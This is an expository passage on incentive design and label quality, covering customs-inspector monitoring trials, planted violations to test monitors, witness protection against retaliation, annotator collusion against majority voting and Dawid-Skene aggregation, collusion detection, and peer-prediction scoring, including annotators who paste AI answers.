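Monitoring achieved much less in the Madagascar customs trial mentioned at the start, where inspectors scanned more shipments but recorded no more fraud. *Does Better Information Curb Customs Fraud?* (Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial, which also tested whether inspectors needed better information. It ran for 14 weeks from October 2018 and used randomly selected high-risk declarations. For some, the customs risk unit wrote the inspector detailed comments, such as what the goods should cost. Others carried a message that auditors would later evaluate how the inspector had handled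 them.

Among declarations without a valuation from GasyNet, the comments nearly doubled recorded fraud, adding 3.1 percentage points to a rate of 3.2%, and raised the tax collected by about 1%. Only comments that gave a price, a weight or an earlier transaction increased recorded fraud.

The Gujarat and Madagascar results probably differ in large part because of what the checkers could see. Madagascar's customs agency had told inspectors that auditors would look for scans, photographs and properly completed forms, and the inspectors did more scans. In Gujarat, the colleges measured the same pollution as the auditor, so the auditor's safest way to match them was to report the true reading.

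Gujarat's auditors could also lose money, while nobody in Madagascar announced any penalty. In a survey before the Madagascar trial, only 6% of inspectors said customs punished unethical behaviour. The trial also followed a period of strikes and overlapped with a presidential election, so inspectors may have expected their superiors to leave soon. Only 196 declarations in the main comparison carried the monitoring message, so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

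The benefit of giving inspectors information is uncertain too, because the researchers measured fraud by the inspectors' own records. Some of the extra fraud they recorded could be extortion of honest importers, which the trial couldn't measure. Chalendard and colleagues think the records mostly reflect real fraud, since undervaluation is so common. The comments may also have worked partly as monitoring, because ignoring a written reference price leaves evidence.

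Information helped less when more money was at stake. This was clearest for declarations on which GasyNet had issued a full valuation. When importers declared half of GasyNet's figure, inspectors raised the value by about 22% if the potential tax was below $10,000, but only about 10% if it was higher. An office that gives inspectors better information could therefore collect many more fraud labels and still have few for the frauds with the most tax at stake.

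### Violations that the office arranges

Someone also has to check the checkers. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010) proposes testing them with violations that their employer secretly arranges. In the paper's first example, a restaurant owner hires a man to compare the till with the night's bills. A flat wage gives the man no reason to count the money, but if the owner pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, the man can report one every night without counting.

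To solve this, the owner takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays the man only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. He has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage.

Rahman's main model has a worker in place of the till. The employer secretly tells the worker to shirk on some occasions, and pays the monitor for correctly reporting whether the worker shirked. In the port, the office could secretly ask importers to put contraband in 10% of containers. If searching a container costs the inspector one unit, then under Rahman's formula the office would pay the inspector 1/0.9, or about 1.11 units, for a correct report of "no fraud" and 1/0.1, or 10 units, for a correct report of "fraud".

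An inspector who searches and reports honestly earns an average of 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 units, and keeps 1 after the cost of searching. One who never searches and always writes "no fraud" earns 0.9 × 1.11 = 1 unit. The two strategies therefore earn the same, and slightly higher rewards would make searching the better choice. If the office planted contraband in only 1% of containers, the reward for finding it would have to be 100 units.

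A monitor may find a shortcut that the employer can't detect. Rahman shows that the employer doesn't therefore need an endless chain of monitors, each checking the one before. If the shortcut produces the same pattern of reports as real monitoring, whatever the worker does, it exposes the worker's violations equally well. The scheme works only if occasional monitoring can reveal every kind of violation the employer wants to prevent.

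Airport security managers already test inspectors by adding images of bombs to their X-ray screens. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, workers who judge image quality sometimes receive images whose quality is already known. Such test cases also measure how reliable a labeler is. An annotator who answers 40 of 50 hidden test questions correctly has an estimated accuracy of 80%, give or take 11 points, provided the test questions look like the real ones and are equally hard. Nobody had to plant violations in Gujarat because, as Duflo and colleagues point out, pollution varies on its own and an auditor can't predict what a back-check will find.

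Rahman assumes that the employer keeps her promises, that nobody minds risk and that very large payments are possible. A more serious problem is collusion. A worker secretly told to shirk can tell the monitor, who then knows the right answer without checking the work. Rahman replies that they have no need to share the secret, and that keeping it is also an equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by changing behaviour alone. This offers little reassurance if the two are already colluding.

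A bribed inspector might not even need a tip. The favoured brokers have told him which containers to let through, so he can do that and still report every container the office planted. The tests would then show only that he pays attention. The office would have to give him the chance to take a bribe to find out whether he takes them. Police departments have done this by setting up fake gambling operations to see whether officers would offer them protection for money.

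### Protecting labelers from retaliation

Some labelers know the truth and are afraid to record it. In the Madagascar survey by Chalendard and colleagues, 31% of inspectors said that businesses regularly threatened them. Anonymous reporting channels are the usual remedy, but they give little protection when only one or two people could have known what was reported. In a later draft of their paper on retaliation, Chassang and Padró i Miquel give the example of two police officers on patrol, one of them corrupt, who will know that his partner reported him if an investigation begins.

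*Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) argues that an employer who relies on a witness to report corruption should make investigations a less reliable sign of what the witness reported. In the paper's model, an official decides whether to be corrupt, and a witness sees the decision and reports "corrupt" or "not corrupt". The employer announces in advance how likely an investigation is after either report. The official never sees the report, but he sees whether an investigation follows and can threaten to harm the witness if one does.

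If the employer investigates only after an accusation, the official loses almost nothing by making this threat, because the witness stays silent, no investigation follows, and the official never has to carry it out. If the employer also investigates some officials whom nobody has accused, the official will sometimes have to punish a witness who kept quiet. In the model, punishing people hurts the official, for example by attracting attention.

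One of their numerical examples shows how much this matters. The official gains 5 units from corruption and loses 10 if he is corrupt and investigated. He also loses 20 for each unit of harm to the witness. If a corrupt official is investigated, the witness gains 4 units after reporting him and 1 after lying for him. We can use these numbers to compare a policy that looks strict with the model's optimal policy.

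| | Strict-looking policy | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of investigation after "corrupt" | 100% | 50% |
| Chance of investigation after "not corrupt" | 1% | about 5% |
| Corrupt official's expected loss if the witness reports him | 10 | 5 |
| Corrupt official's expected loss if he silences the witness | 0.9 | 5 |
| Outcome | Corruption and no reports | No corruption |

Under the strict-looking policy, threatening about 4 units of harm is enough to silence the witness. The official has to carry out the threat in only 1% of cases, so his expected loss is 1% of (10 + 20 × 4), or 0.9, which is well below the 5 he gains. Under the optimal policy, he has to threaten slightly more and carry out the threat about five times as often. His expected loss is then 5 whether or not he silences the witness, which cancels his gain. (The model assumes that an official who gains nothing from corruption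 stays honest.)

The first policy would give a model builder a file full of false "not corrupt" labels. Chassang and Padró i Miquel prove that any complaint rate is compatible with any amount of corruption, so the employer can't estimate corruption from the number of complaints in a single file. But the employer can learn something by raising both investigation rates in the same proportion, because a witness's report then changes only if the official's behaviour does. If the share of officials who draw complaints falls from 30% to 12%, the share who are corrupt must have fallen by at least 18 percentage points.

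The employer can also add the noise when the witness reports. A witness who wants to make an accusation privately chooses a lottery with a 50% chance of triggering an investigation, and one who doesn't chooses a lottery with a 5% chance. The employer records only the result, so a leaked file can't prove what the witness chose, but the employer can still estimate the overall share of accusations. If 14% of the lotteries trigger an investigation, that share is (0.14 − 0.05) / (0.50 − 0.05), or 20%. This is the correction for random label errors described earlier, except that the employer knows the error rates exactly because it chose them. The correction recovers only what witnesses reported, and their reports may still be false.

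Their general model doesn't require the employer to know what people gain or lose, but it assumes that the employer can commit to the announced odds and that witnesses don't prefer to lie if an investigation is coming anyway. Malicious witnesses are a problem because the noise that protects honest witnesses also hides people who accuse the innocent.

The most obvious objection to the optimal policy is that it ignores half of all accusations and investigates people nobody has accused. A government that did this could appear to be shielding its friends. With the numbers above, it could instead investigate every accusation and about 10% of unaccused officials, which would protect witnesses equally well but cost more.

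There is little evidence from practice. Until 2004, the British panel that reviews company accounts investigated only after complaints and received about four a year. It then began investigating some companies without a complaint, and from 2005 to 2011 it received about 50 complaints a year. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest that companies' own auditors may have felt safer reporting their clients, but they call this an anecdote with other possible explanations.

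Deliberate noise also works better against threats than against bribes. The argument holds for bribes only if the official pays nothing when there is no investigation. A broker who pays an inspector for every container that passes without an investigation violates this condition, so the office would still need someone to open the containers again.

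## Annotator collusion and the failure of majority voting

Checking labels against the truth is expensive, so companies that buy labels often ask several annotators the same question and take the majority answer. This works well if the annotators make mistakes independently. Suppose three annotators each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time. All three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of questions, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right on 89.6%.

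Suppose two of the three annotators flip one coin for each question and both submit the result. They always form the majority, so the majority is right half the time, whatever the honest annotator says. If they instead shared one honest answer, the majority would be right 80% of the time, the same as a single honest annotator, though the company would have paid for three labels.

Correlated errors also reduce the value of extra labels, even when annotators don't collude. Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect. If ten annotators' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so averaging their answers reduces chance error only as much as averaging the answers of 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8, independent annotators.

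*Collusion Detection and Ground Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing for Labeling Tasks* (Song, Liu and Zhang, 2021) lists three common forms of collusion: workers solve a task together and submit the same answer, copy from one another, or register several accounts and answer the same question more than once. Annotators who paste in answers from the same AI model can have a similar effect without any contact with each other.

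### The Dawid-Skene method

Majority voting gives a careless annotator as much weight as a careful one. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate each annotator's accuracy without knowing any true answers:

1. Guess the true answers, usually by majority vote.
2. Estimate each annotator's accuracy from how often they match the current guesses.
3. Recalculate how likely each answer is, giving more weight to annotators who seem accurate.
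4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

In step 3, a label from an annotator with an estimated accuracy of 80% multiplies the odds of that answer by 0.8/0.2 = 4, while a label from an annotator with 60% accuracy multiplies them by only 1.5. The full method also lets each annotator's accuracy vary with the true answer.

The method often works well. Ibrahim and colleagues report that, on three sets of labels from Mechanical Turk workers, it had lower error rates than majority voting: 12% instead of 21% on bird photographs, 7% instead of 10% on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and 30% instead of 35% on search results. The method is still in use. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used it to combine the labels of two AI models, starting from 400 trusted human labels.

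But multiplying the odds is valid only if the annotators' errors are independent. Suppose three honest annotators are each right 70% of the time, and two colluding annotators both submit the result of the same coin flip. The majority vote matches the coin flip unless all three honest annotators disagree with it, so the majority is right on 65.8% of questions.

| Estimated accuracy | Each honest annotator | Each bloc member |
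|---|---|---|
| After the majority vote | 68.5% | 81.5% |
| After the next round | 50% | 100% |
| True accuracy | 70% | 50% |

The bloc members match the majority more often because their two votes help to decide it. Each of them now multiplies the odds by 4.4, or about 19 for the pair. Each honest annotator multiplies them by 2.2, which comes to about 10 for all three. The coin therefore wins every question in the next round, even when the honest annotators all disagree with it, and the estimates stop changing. The method gives the bloc a perfect score and rates the honest annotators as guessing. Discarding the bloc and taking the majority of the other three would have given the right answer 78.4% of the time. (This calculation treats the likelier answer as certain in each round. Keeping the probabilities takes more rounds but has the same result.)

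Song and colleagues simulated ten workers, three of whom colluded. A version of Dawid-Skene with a single accuracy estimate for each worker treated the colluders as experts, and it did worse than majority voting when the colluders shared random answers.

Even knowing every annotator's true accuracy would not solve the problem. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, constructed an example with three annotators, two of whom tend to vote alike. A method given each annotator's exact error rates, but which assumed independence, assigned a probability of 97% to an answer whose true probability was 4%. They also proved that if there is a fixed chance that nearly all annotators lean the wrong way together, a method that assumes independence keeps making errors however many annotators vote, even if each is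 better than chance.

### Detecting workers who copy to save effort

Some colluders only want to be paid without doing the work and don't care what the answer is. *Detecting Non-Adversarial Collusion in Crowdsourcing* (KhudaBukhsh, Carbonell and Jansen, 2014) studied workers who copied a colleague's product ratings and changed a few by a point or so to avoid detection. An e-commerce company supplied 123 people's ratings of 20 products, on a scale of 1 to 10. Thirty-six of the raters had admitted colluding, in about six groups of two to eleven.

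Their method subtracts each product's average rating, so that two people don't look similar just because they both like a popular product. It then measures how similar each pair's adjusted ratings are, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and flags pairs above 0.85. It classified 93.5% of the raters correctly and caught about 95% of the colluders, but about one in seven of the people it flagged had not admitted colluding. The researchers chose this method from several because it did best on this dataset and on simulated data, so it might do worse elsewhere.

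Nobody was trying to promote a product, but copying still distorted the averages because one person's opinion could count up to eleven times. The average was off by at least 5.3% for half the products and by 17.9% for the worst one. Counting each detected group as one rater reduced these errors to 0.7% and 2.9%.

The method suits matters of taste, where two strangers are unlikely to agree about 20 unrelated products. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues warn that it may fail when questions have a right answer, because it could flag people who agree only because they are right.

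### Separating copying from skill

Song and colleagues address this by asking whether two workers agree more often than their accuracies would explain. For each pair, they estimate H, the probability that the two collude on a given question. They assume that colluding workers always give the same answer and that other workers answer independently, so

share of matching answers = H + (1 − H) × the share expected from independent work.

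Two independent workers who are each 80% accurate should agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of yes-or-no questions. If they agree on 84%, H is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 50%. Two workers who are each 99% accurate should agree on 98% of questions, so that much agreement is no reason to suspect them.

The workers' accuracies are unknown, so the method estimates them together with H for every pair. A penalty sets small values of H to zero to limit false accusations of collusion. The more likely a pair is to have colluded, the less weight the method gives to their matching answers when it infers the true answers.

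In one simulation, five of the ten workers shared a random answer to every question. Majority voting and the methods that assume independence were right about half the time. The pairwise method was right more than 80% of the time, but only with many questions and a model that gave each worker a separate accuracy.

The gains on real labels were less consistent. Song and colleagues had to choose a model of how workers behave when they are not colluding, and the results depended heavily on that choice. In one test, workers judged whether photographs contained a duck. With a model that gave every worker the same accuracy, allowing for collusion raised the share of correct answers from 68% to about 74%. With a more flexible model and the true proportion of duck photographs, the share rose from 61% to over 90%. But with a model that gave each worker a separate accuracy, and the same true proportion,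 the share fell from 59% to 41%. The method also reduced accuracy from 72% to 65% in one test of matching documents to topics, where a typical pair of workers had only about 16 questions in common.

### Finding a group from its agreement rates

A group can also collude to get wrong answers accepted. In *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, Traganitis and Giannakis (2021) look for such groups in a table of how often each pair of annotators agrees. If honest annotators make independent errors, a few numbers per annotator (four for yes-or-no questions) are enough to predict how often any two of them agree. Colluders' agreement with each other generally doesn't fit this pattern, so the method can split the annotators into two groups.

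The split does not show which group is honest, so Traganitis and Giannakis assume either that most annotators are honest or that one particular annotator is trustworthy. They also assume that the colluders cannot see the honest annotators' answers, and that more than four annotators are honest for yes-or-no questions, or more than nine for questions with three possible answers.

The simulation had 60 annotators and 5,000 questions. The adversaries all gave the same wrong answers to half the questions and the right answers to the rest. As the share of adversaries grew, the accuracy of Dawid-Skene soon fell to about 50%, while the new method detected the adversaries almost perfectly. It also did well on six real datasets, but the adversaries added to those were simulated, so the tests don't show how well it would detect real colluders. When adversaries corrupted only a small share of the answers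 and imitated honest annotators on the rest, the method put everyone in one group and detected no adversaries.

Recent work on peer review has a similar weakness. *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026) applies three tests to data from ICLR, a machine-learning conference. One was nearly perfect at detecting groups of about 20 that used suppression tactics. Another needed groups of about 50. The third detected open coordination or mutual promotion in groups of 80 or more, but missed subtler collusion even in the largest groups tested. Together, the tests detected collusion in smaller groups.

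### Honest reasons to agree

Annotators can make the same mistakes without colluding. Those who learned from the same faulty manual will repeat its errors, and people who have never met may share a prejudice or fall for the same trick question.

The bird photographs show how easily a method can misclassify this as collusion. In one set, workers had to distinguish two species of blue bird. When Song and colleagues assumed that everyone was equally accurate, their method flagged 446 of 741 pairs of workers. When they allowed each worker a separate error rate for each species, it flagged none. The apparent collusion may have reflected only workers' different tendencies to favour one species. In the duck test, the equal-accuracy model flagged 967 of 1,310 pairs. It seems unlikely that three-quarters of the pairs were copying. Some of the photographs were of grebes, which look like ducks, so many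 workers may have made the same honest mistake.

A company that only wants better labels may not need to know why annotators agree. Ibrahim and colleagues describe methods that sort annotators into groups with similar errors, estimate one answer per group, and then combine the groups' answers. This stops a large group from deciding the label by size alone, whether its members colluded or took the same course. The methods require the groups' errors to be independent of each other.

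Balasubramanian and colleagues instead estimate how strongly each pair of annotators tends to vote together, and let this vary with the true answer. They tested the method with six AI models as annotators. Such models share training data, so their errors can be related (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*, 2026). The method was more accurate than a weighted vote that assumed independence, scoring 90% rather than 82% on judging whether a passage answers a question, 79% rather than 72% on identifying toxic comments, and 68% rather than 61% on spotting faulty summaries. For the comments, though, the "true" answer was a vote among human annotators, so any prejudice most of them shared would have counted as correct.

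The cause does matter if the company wants to dismiss someone or prevent the problem from recurring. Shared wrong answers are better evidence of copying than shared right ones, especially if there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose two independent annotators are each 80% accurate on questions with five options, and their mistakes are spread evenly. They should choose the same wrong option on 0.2 × 0.2 / 4 = 1% of questions. A higher rate suggests copying, but honest annotators would also exceed 1% if one wrong option were particularly tempting.

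A company could get better evidence by shuffling the questions so that two suspected copiers rarely see the same one at the same time. This makes copying harder, so their excess agreement should fall if it comes from copying and stay the same if it comes from a shared manual or prejudice. Where workers choose their own tasks, the company could also check whether certain workers choose the same tasks more often than expected by chance, much as Chalendard and colleagues did with brokers and inspectors.

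### When most annotators collude

The pairwise method failed in one of Song and colleagues' simulations, in which five of the ten workers colluded to answer every question wrongly. As with the three inspectors earlier, the labels also fit a second solution with "yes" and "no" swapped. Researchers usually rule out that solution by assuming that most workers are right more often than wrong, which was not true here. When the five lied on only half the questions, the method performed fairly well given enough data, because lying part of the time left evidence of coordination.

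Song and colleagues think that a large group is very unlikely to lie every time. But a bloc with a particular interest has no reason to lie every time, and its answers can look better than those of honest annotators. Suppose an online shop asks ten annotators whether each of 1,000 customer reviews is genuine. One seller has 100 of these reviews, 40 of them fake, and pays six of the annotators to call all 100 genuine. The six label the other 900 reviews honestly and independently, and are right 90% of the time. The four honest annotators are right 90% of the time on all 1,000.

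Even when all four honest annotators recognise one of the seller's fakes, the bloc outvotes them six to four. If Dawid-Skene assumes that every annotator is 90% accurate, each vote shifts the odds by a factor of 9 towards its label, so the odds that the review is genuine are 9⁶ to 9⁴, or 81 to 1. The method accepts all 40 fakes and then rates the bloc as more accurate than the honest annotators.

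| | Honest annotators | Bloc members |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy, all reviews | 90% | 87% |
| Estimated accuracy | 87% | 91% |
| How often two of them agree | 82% | 84% |
| Agreement expected from estimated accuracy | 77% | 84% |
| Apparent rate of copying (H) | 21% | 1% |

An analyst who put these estimates into the pairwise formula would conclude that the honest annotators were copying from each other. They agree about the seller's fake reviews because the reviews are fake, but the method has already classified those reviews as genuine.

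The shop might notice that the six never mark any of this seller's reviews as fake, although ordinary mistakes should have led each of them to mark about ten. The bloc can remove this clue by having each member mark a random tenth of the reviews as fake. The labels then fit two explanations equally well. Either 40 reviews are fake and six annotators are lying, or all 100 are genuine and four annotators share a prejudice against some of them. As with the two ports, more labels of the same kind would not show which explanation is correct.

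The shop has to assume something about whom or what to trust. It would get the wrong answer if it assumed that most annotators were honest, but the right one if it trusted a particular annotator and chose one of the four. Song and colleagues suggest using "gold tasks", their term for test questions with known answers, like those on Mechanical Turk. The shop would then have to trust the source of those answers instead of an annotator.

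Gold tasks help only if they include cases the bloc lies about. Only 4% of the reviews are this seller's fakes, so ten gold tasks chosen at random would include none of them about two-thirds of the time, and the six would pass as reliable. The shop should instead choose some gold tasks for each seller. Writing its own fake reviews of the seller's products might fail for the same reason as planting contraband at the port, since the bloc could report every fake the seller hadn't ordered. The shop would do better to use fakes the seller did order, which it might identify from sales records showing that the reviewer never bought the product.

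## Scoring labelers against each other: peer prediction

Peer prediction is meant to work without test questions or other trusted labels. It scores each labeler's reports by how well they help predict other labelers' reports, and pays labelers according to their scores. The aim is for honest work to earn more than guessing or lying. The methods in the previous section instead look for collusion in labels that already exist.

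### Paying for prediction instead of agreement

Paying labelers for agreeing with each other, the obvious scheme, can reward lying. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) explain why with an example in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. A product is equally likely to be good or bad, and good products satisfy 85% of buyers while bad ones satisfy 45%. A dissatisfied buyer should suspect that the product is bad, but she should still think there is a 54% chance that the next buyer will be satisfied. If a review site pays her for matching the next review, she does better to say that she was satisfied.

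Miller and colleagues would have the site turn her review into a forecast of the next one. The site calculates that the next buyer will be satisfied with probability 71% if she was satisfied and 54% if she wasn't. It then pays her according to how much probability the forecast gave to what the next buyer actually reports. One suitable formula is the logarithm of that probability. For the dissatisfied buyer, the expected scores are:

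- honest review: 0.54 ln 0.54 + 0.46 ln 0.46 = −0.69
- false review: 0.54 ln 0.71 + 0.46 ln 0.29 = −0.75

The honest review scores higher because the logarithm is a proper scoring rule, under which people expect the best score from the forecast they believe. The buyer doesn't have to calculate anything, but she has to trust that the site's forecast is right. The site can add a constant to make the payments positive, or scale them all up to compensate reviewers for their effort, without making lying more attractive.

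The scheme has two weaknesses. The site must know how common good products are and how often each kind satisfies buyers, and reviewers could agree to write "satisfied" every time. Each would then score ln 0.71, or −0.34, which is higher than the honest reviewers' average of about −0.63. Miller and colleagues suggest choosing the comparison reviewer at random after all the reviews are in, and calling in an outside expert when the pattern of reviews looks suspicious. They also show that if reviewers fund each other's payments, they can't all gain money by colluding, though they could still all avoid the effort of trying the product.

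### Subtracting agreement across different cases

*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) proposed a rule for yes-or-no questions that addresses both weaknesses. Because most labelers judge many cases, the rule can score a labeler by how often they agree with a colleague on the same case, minus how often the two labelers' answers would match on different cases.

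Suppose that 10% of import declarations are fraudulent and that every inspector who does the work is right 90% of the time. Two such inspectors agree on the same declaration with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Each reports fraud on 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of declarations, so their labels for two different declarations match with probability 0.18² + 0.82² = 0.705. Inspectors who do the work therefore score an average of 0.82 − 0.705 = 0.115.

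An inspector who never opens a container and always writes "clean" would match an honest colleague 82% of the time, exactly as often as another honest inspector would. Paying for agreement alone would give that inspector no reason to work. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, the inspector scores 0.82 − 0.82 = 0, because the two inspectors' reports match just as often when they are about different containers. If everyone always writes "clean", all reports match, whether on the same container or different ones, so each inspector scores 1 − 1 = 0. An inspector who flips a coin also scores zero.

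The office doesn't need to know the fraud rate or the inspectors' accuracy, because it can estimate the deduction from their labels on other declarations. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) extends the rule to questions with more than two answers. Its version, correlated agreement, counts two answers as agreeing if they occur on the same case more often than chance would predict. For example, one inspector's "wrong weight" could count as agreeing with another's "wrong value".

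### When honesty is the best reply

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work by everyone is an equilibrium, meaning that if all the other labelers work carefully and report what they see, each labeler's expected pay is highest from doing the same. The proof requires that labelers who make an effort are right more than half the time, that they can't tell which of their cases the office will compare with a weaker colleague's, and that the payments are large enough to cover the effort. It doesn't show that honesty is best when other labelers are lying.

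Large payments could also outweigh a bribe, as long as the other inspectors are honest. Fraud is rare in the example, so an inspector who thinks he has found it is right only half the time, and the chance that an honest colleague also reports fraud is 50%. After the deduction, reporting the fraud earns 0.50 − 0.18 = 0.32 units and clearing the declaration earns 0.50 − 0.82 = −0.32. Honest reporting therefore earns 0.64 units more, so the office would have to pay more than $1,562 per unit to outweigh a $1,000 bribe. Honest inspectors would then earn about $180 per declaration on average. The office could recover this by cutting their fixed wages, but their pay would depend heavily on luck.

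Now suppose that all the other inspectors clear every declaration from the favoured brokers, who file a tenth of the total, and label the rest honestly. They report fraud on about 16% of all declarations. An inspector who finds contraband in a favoured broker's container earns 0 − 0.16 = −0.16 for reporting it and 1 − 0.84 = 0.16 for clearing it. The only remaining honest inspector would therefore lose money by reporting the contraband, even if nobody had offered a bribe.

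### Answering by an irrelevant feature

Labelers who coordinate can score higher than honest ones. Without opening any containers, two inspectors could agree to write "fraud" for even serial numbers and "clean" for odd ones. They would always agree on the same declaration. Because half of all containers have even serial numbers, they would match on different declarations half the time, so each would score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. That is more than four times what honest inspectors score. Even two inspectors who never made a mistake would score only 1 − (0.1² + 0.9²) = 0.18.

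This is an equilibrium too, because an inspector who switches to honest work while the other keeps using serial numbers drops from 0.5 to 0. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that no equilibrium has a higher payoff than honest work, but their proof assumes that labelers can't tell cases apart before working on them, and serial numbers let them do so.

Dasgupta and Ghosh also assume that labelers don't know whom the office will compare them with, which they take to rule out collusion. Secrecy would stop two friends from copying each other's answers, but strangers could still follow a rule such as "even means fraud" that spread through an online forum. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) discusses earlier research on this weak form of collusion, in which labelers settle on the best-paid strategy before seeing any cases.

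Trusted labelers help prevent laziness but do much less to prevent coordination. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that even a tiny chance of being compared with a trusted labeler rules out the equilibria in which everyone guesses or always gives the same answer. Those strategies earn nothing, so any chance of a positive score makes honest work better. The office doesn't need to know which labelers are trustworthy.

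The inspectors who use serial numbers, however, earn 0.5 whenever the office compares them with each other. An inspector who leaves the scheme earns 0.115 when compared with a trusted labeler and nothing otherwise. Inspectors therefore earn more by leaving only if more than 81% of comparisons are with trusted labelers. If the office knew who those labelers were and used them for 10% of comparisons, it would have to pay about 39 times the normal rate for those comparisons to make leaving worthwhile.

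At that point, the office is mostly paying inspectors to match trusted labels, which it could do without peer prediction. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) compares spot checks alone with spot checks combined with peer prediction. It proves that, for a wide range of peer-prediction rules, the combination needs at least as many checks as spot checks alone to make honesty the best outcome for every labeler. This is because the checks in the combination must also outweigh the reward for matching other labelers. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) calls this potentially a very strong critique, because many real settings contain signals that take little effort to observe and that labelers could coordinate on.

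### Annotators who submit AI answers

AI models now provide such a signal for almost any labeling task, because annotators can all paste in answers from the same model. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which as many as 40% of workers on Mechanical Turk used AI to write summaries. Multiple-choice labels are harder to check for AI use than summaries because they have no writing style to examine.

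An AI label may be more accurate than a hurried person's. But a company that pays for human preferences, or for people's views on which comments are offensive, doesn't get them if the labels come from a model.

Zhang and colleagues adapt the correlated-agreement rule to this problem. The company asks an AI model the same questions, groups them by the model's answers, and applies the rule separately to each group. Annotators then earn nothing for agreement that the AI's answers explain.

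For example, suppose 30% of comments are toxic, honest annotators are right 90% of the time, and an AI model is right 80% of the time. The model always gives the same answer to the same comment, and its mistakes are unrelated to the annotators'.

| | Ordinary score | Score within groups |
|---|---|---|
| Two honest annotators | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| One honest, one pasting AI answers | 0.20 | 0 |
| Two pasting AI answers | 0.47 | 0 |

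The two cheats score highest under the ordinary rule. Within the comments that the model calls toxic, however, both cheats always write "toxic", so they match as often on different comments as on the same one and score zero. Honest annotators still score above zero because they agree about which of the model's answers are wrong.

Real models don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the company's copy of the answers won't match the cheats' exactly. Zhang and colleagues tested this with five models, including GPT-4, on two collections of human labels: 3,459 social-media comments and 10,461 comparisons of AI answers. Even when the company used the same model as the cheats, some of the agreement between AI answers remained, but it was weaker than the agreement between people. In theory, that is enough for honest work to score higher than pasting AI answers or guessing on some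 or all of the questions.

It isn't enough against more elaborate strategies. An annotator could do the work, consult the AI as well, and answer "yes" if either says "yes". Zhang and colleagues show that such strategies can score higher than honesty when the company's copy doesn't account for all of the AI agreement, and they think detecting these strategies might require many trusted labels. They consider them impractical for people who only want to save effort. An annotator with a stake in the labels would have more reason to try them.

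To test detection, the researchers replaced some of the human annotators with simulated cheats. Some submitted GPT-4's answers, some guessed, and some nearly always gave the most common answer. On the comparisons of AI answers, the new score rated a real annotator above a cheat 85% of the time on average, compared with 70% for ordinary correlated agreement and 68% for the Dawid-Skene method. Its rate was at least 77% in nine-tenths of the simulated crowds, while the other two methods did worse than chance in the worst tenth. On labels for toxic comments, the gap was smaller, with 91% for the new score and 89% for ordinary correlated agreement.

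Some of the original annotators may have been cheating too, which would make every method look worse than it is. If the company doesn't know which model the cheats use, Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating the score for several models and keeping the lowest. When only a few annotators cheat, or each uses a different model, the Dawid-Skene method works well because the cheats' labels differ from most of the others. The new method also assumes that people are better judges than the AI. If the AI is much better, the agreement that remains between people may consist of shared mistakes, which the company would then reward.

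A company can use these scores without basing anyone's pay on them. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) points out that any peer-prediction payment can also serve as a measure of label quality. A model builder could therefore score an old dataset and drop the labelers who scored badly. But the equilibrium argument wouldn't apply, because those labelers had no incentive to maximize a score that didn't exist when they labeled the data.

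### Comparing declarations from the same broker

The customs office could adapt this idea by comparing a broker's declarations only with others from the same broker. Inspectors who clear everything from a favoured broker would then score 1 − 1 = 0. A lone inspector who reports a fraud would score 0 − 0 = 0, because the others' labels never match a report of fraud on any of that broker's cargo. The inspector would no longer lose money by reporting honestly but would not gain any either, so even a small bribe could persuade them to clear the cargo.

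The office would need some trusted labels to make honest reports more profitable than dishonest ones. Suppose a trusted team that is right 90% of the time provides a tenth of the comparisons for a broker whose true fraud rate is 30%. Reporting a fraud would then be worth about 0.08 units more than clearing it. To outweigh a $1,000 bribe, the office would have to pay about $12,600 per unit, roughly eight times what it would pay if all the other inspectors were honest.

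If the office sorted containers by odd or even serial number, the serial-number trick would likewise score zero. But the inspectors could switch to the container's colour or the importer's initial, and the office can't sort by a feature it hasn't thought of.

### Scoring AI models with a weaker model

Peer prediction might also help developers train and evaluate AI models on questions that nobody available can reliably mark. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, have several AI models answer the same question and give the models three roles. The source is the model they are scoring. The target is another model that answered the question. The expert is a separate model, possibly a much weaker one, that estimates how likely the target's exact answer is, both with and without seeing the source's answer. The source's score is

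log Pr(target's answer, given the source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer).

If the source's answer triples the probability that the expert gives to the target's answer, the score is ln 3, or about 1.1. If it halves the probability, the score is −0.69. Every model serves as both source and target, and the scores add up over all pairs and experts. The expert also sees the source's and target's answers to three earlier questions, which can show how the two models' answers tend to relate.

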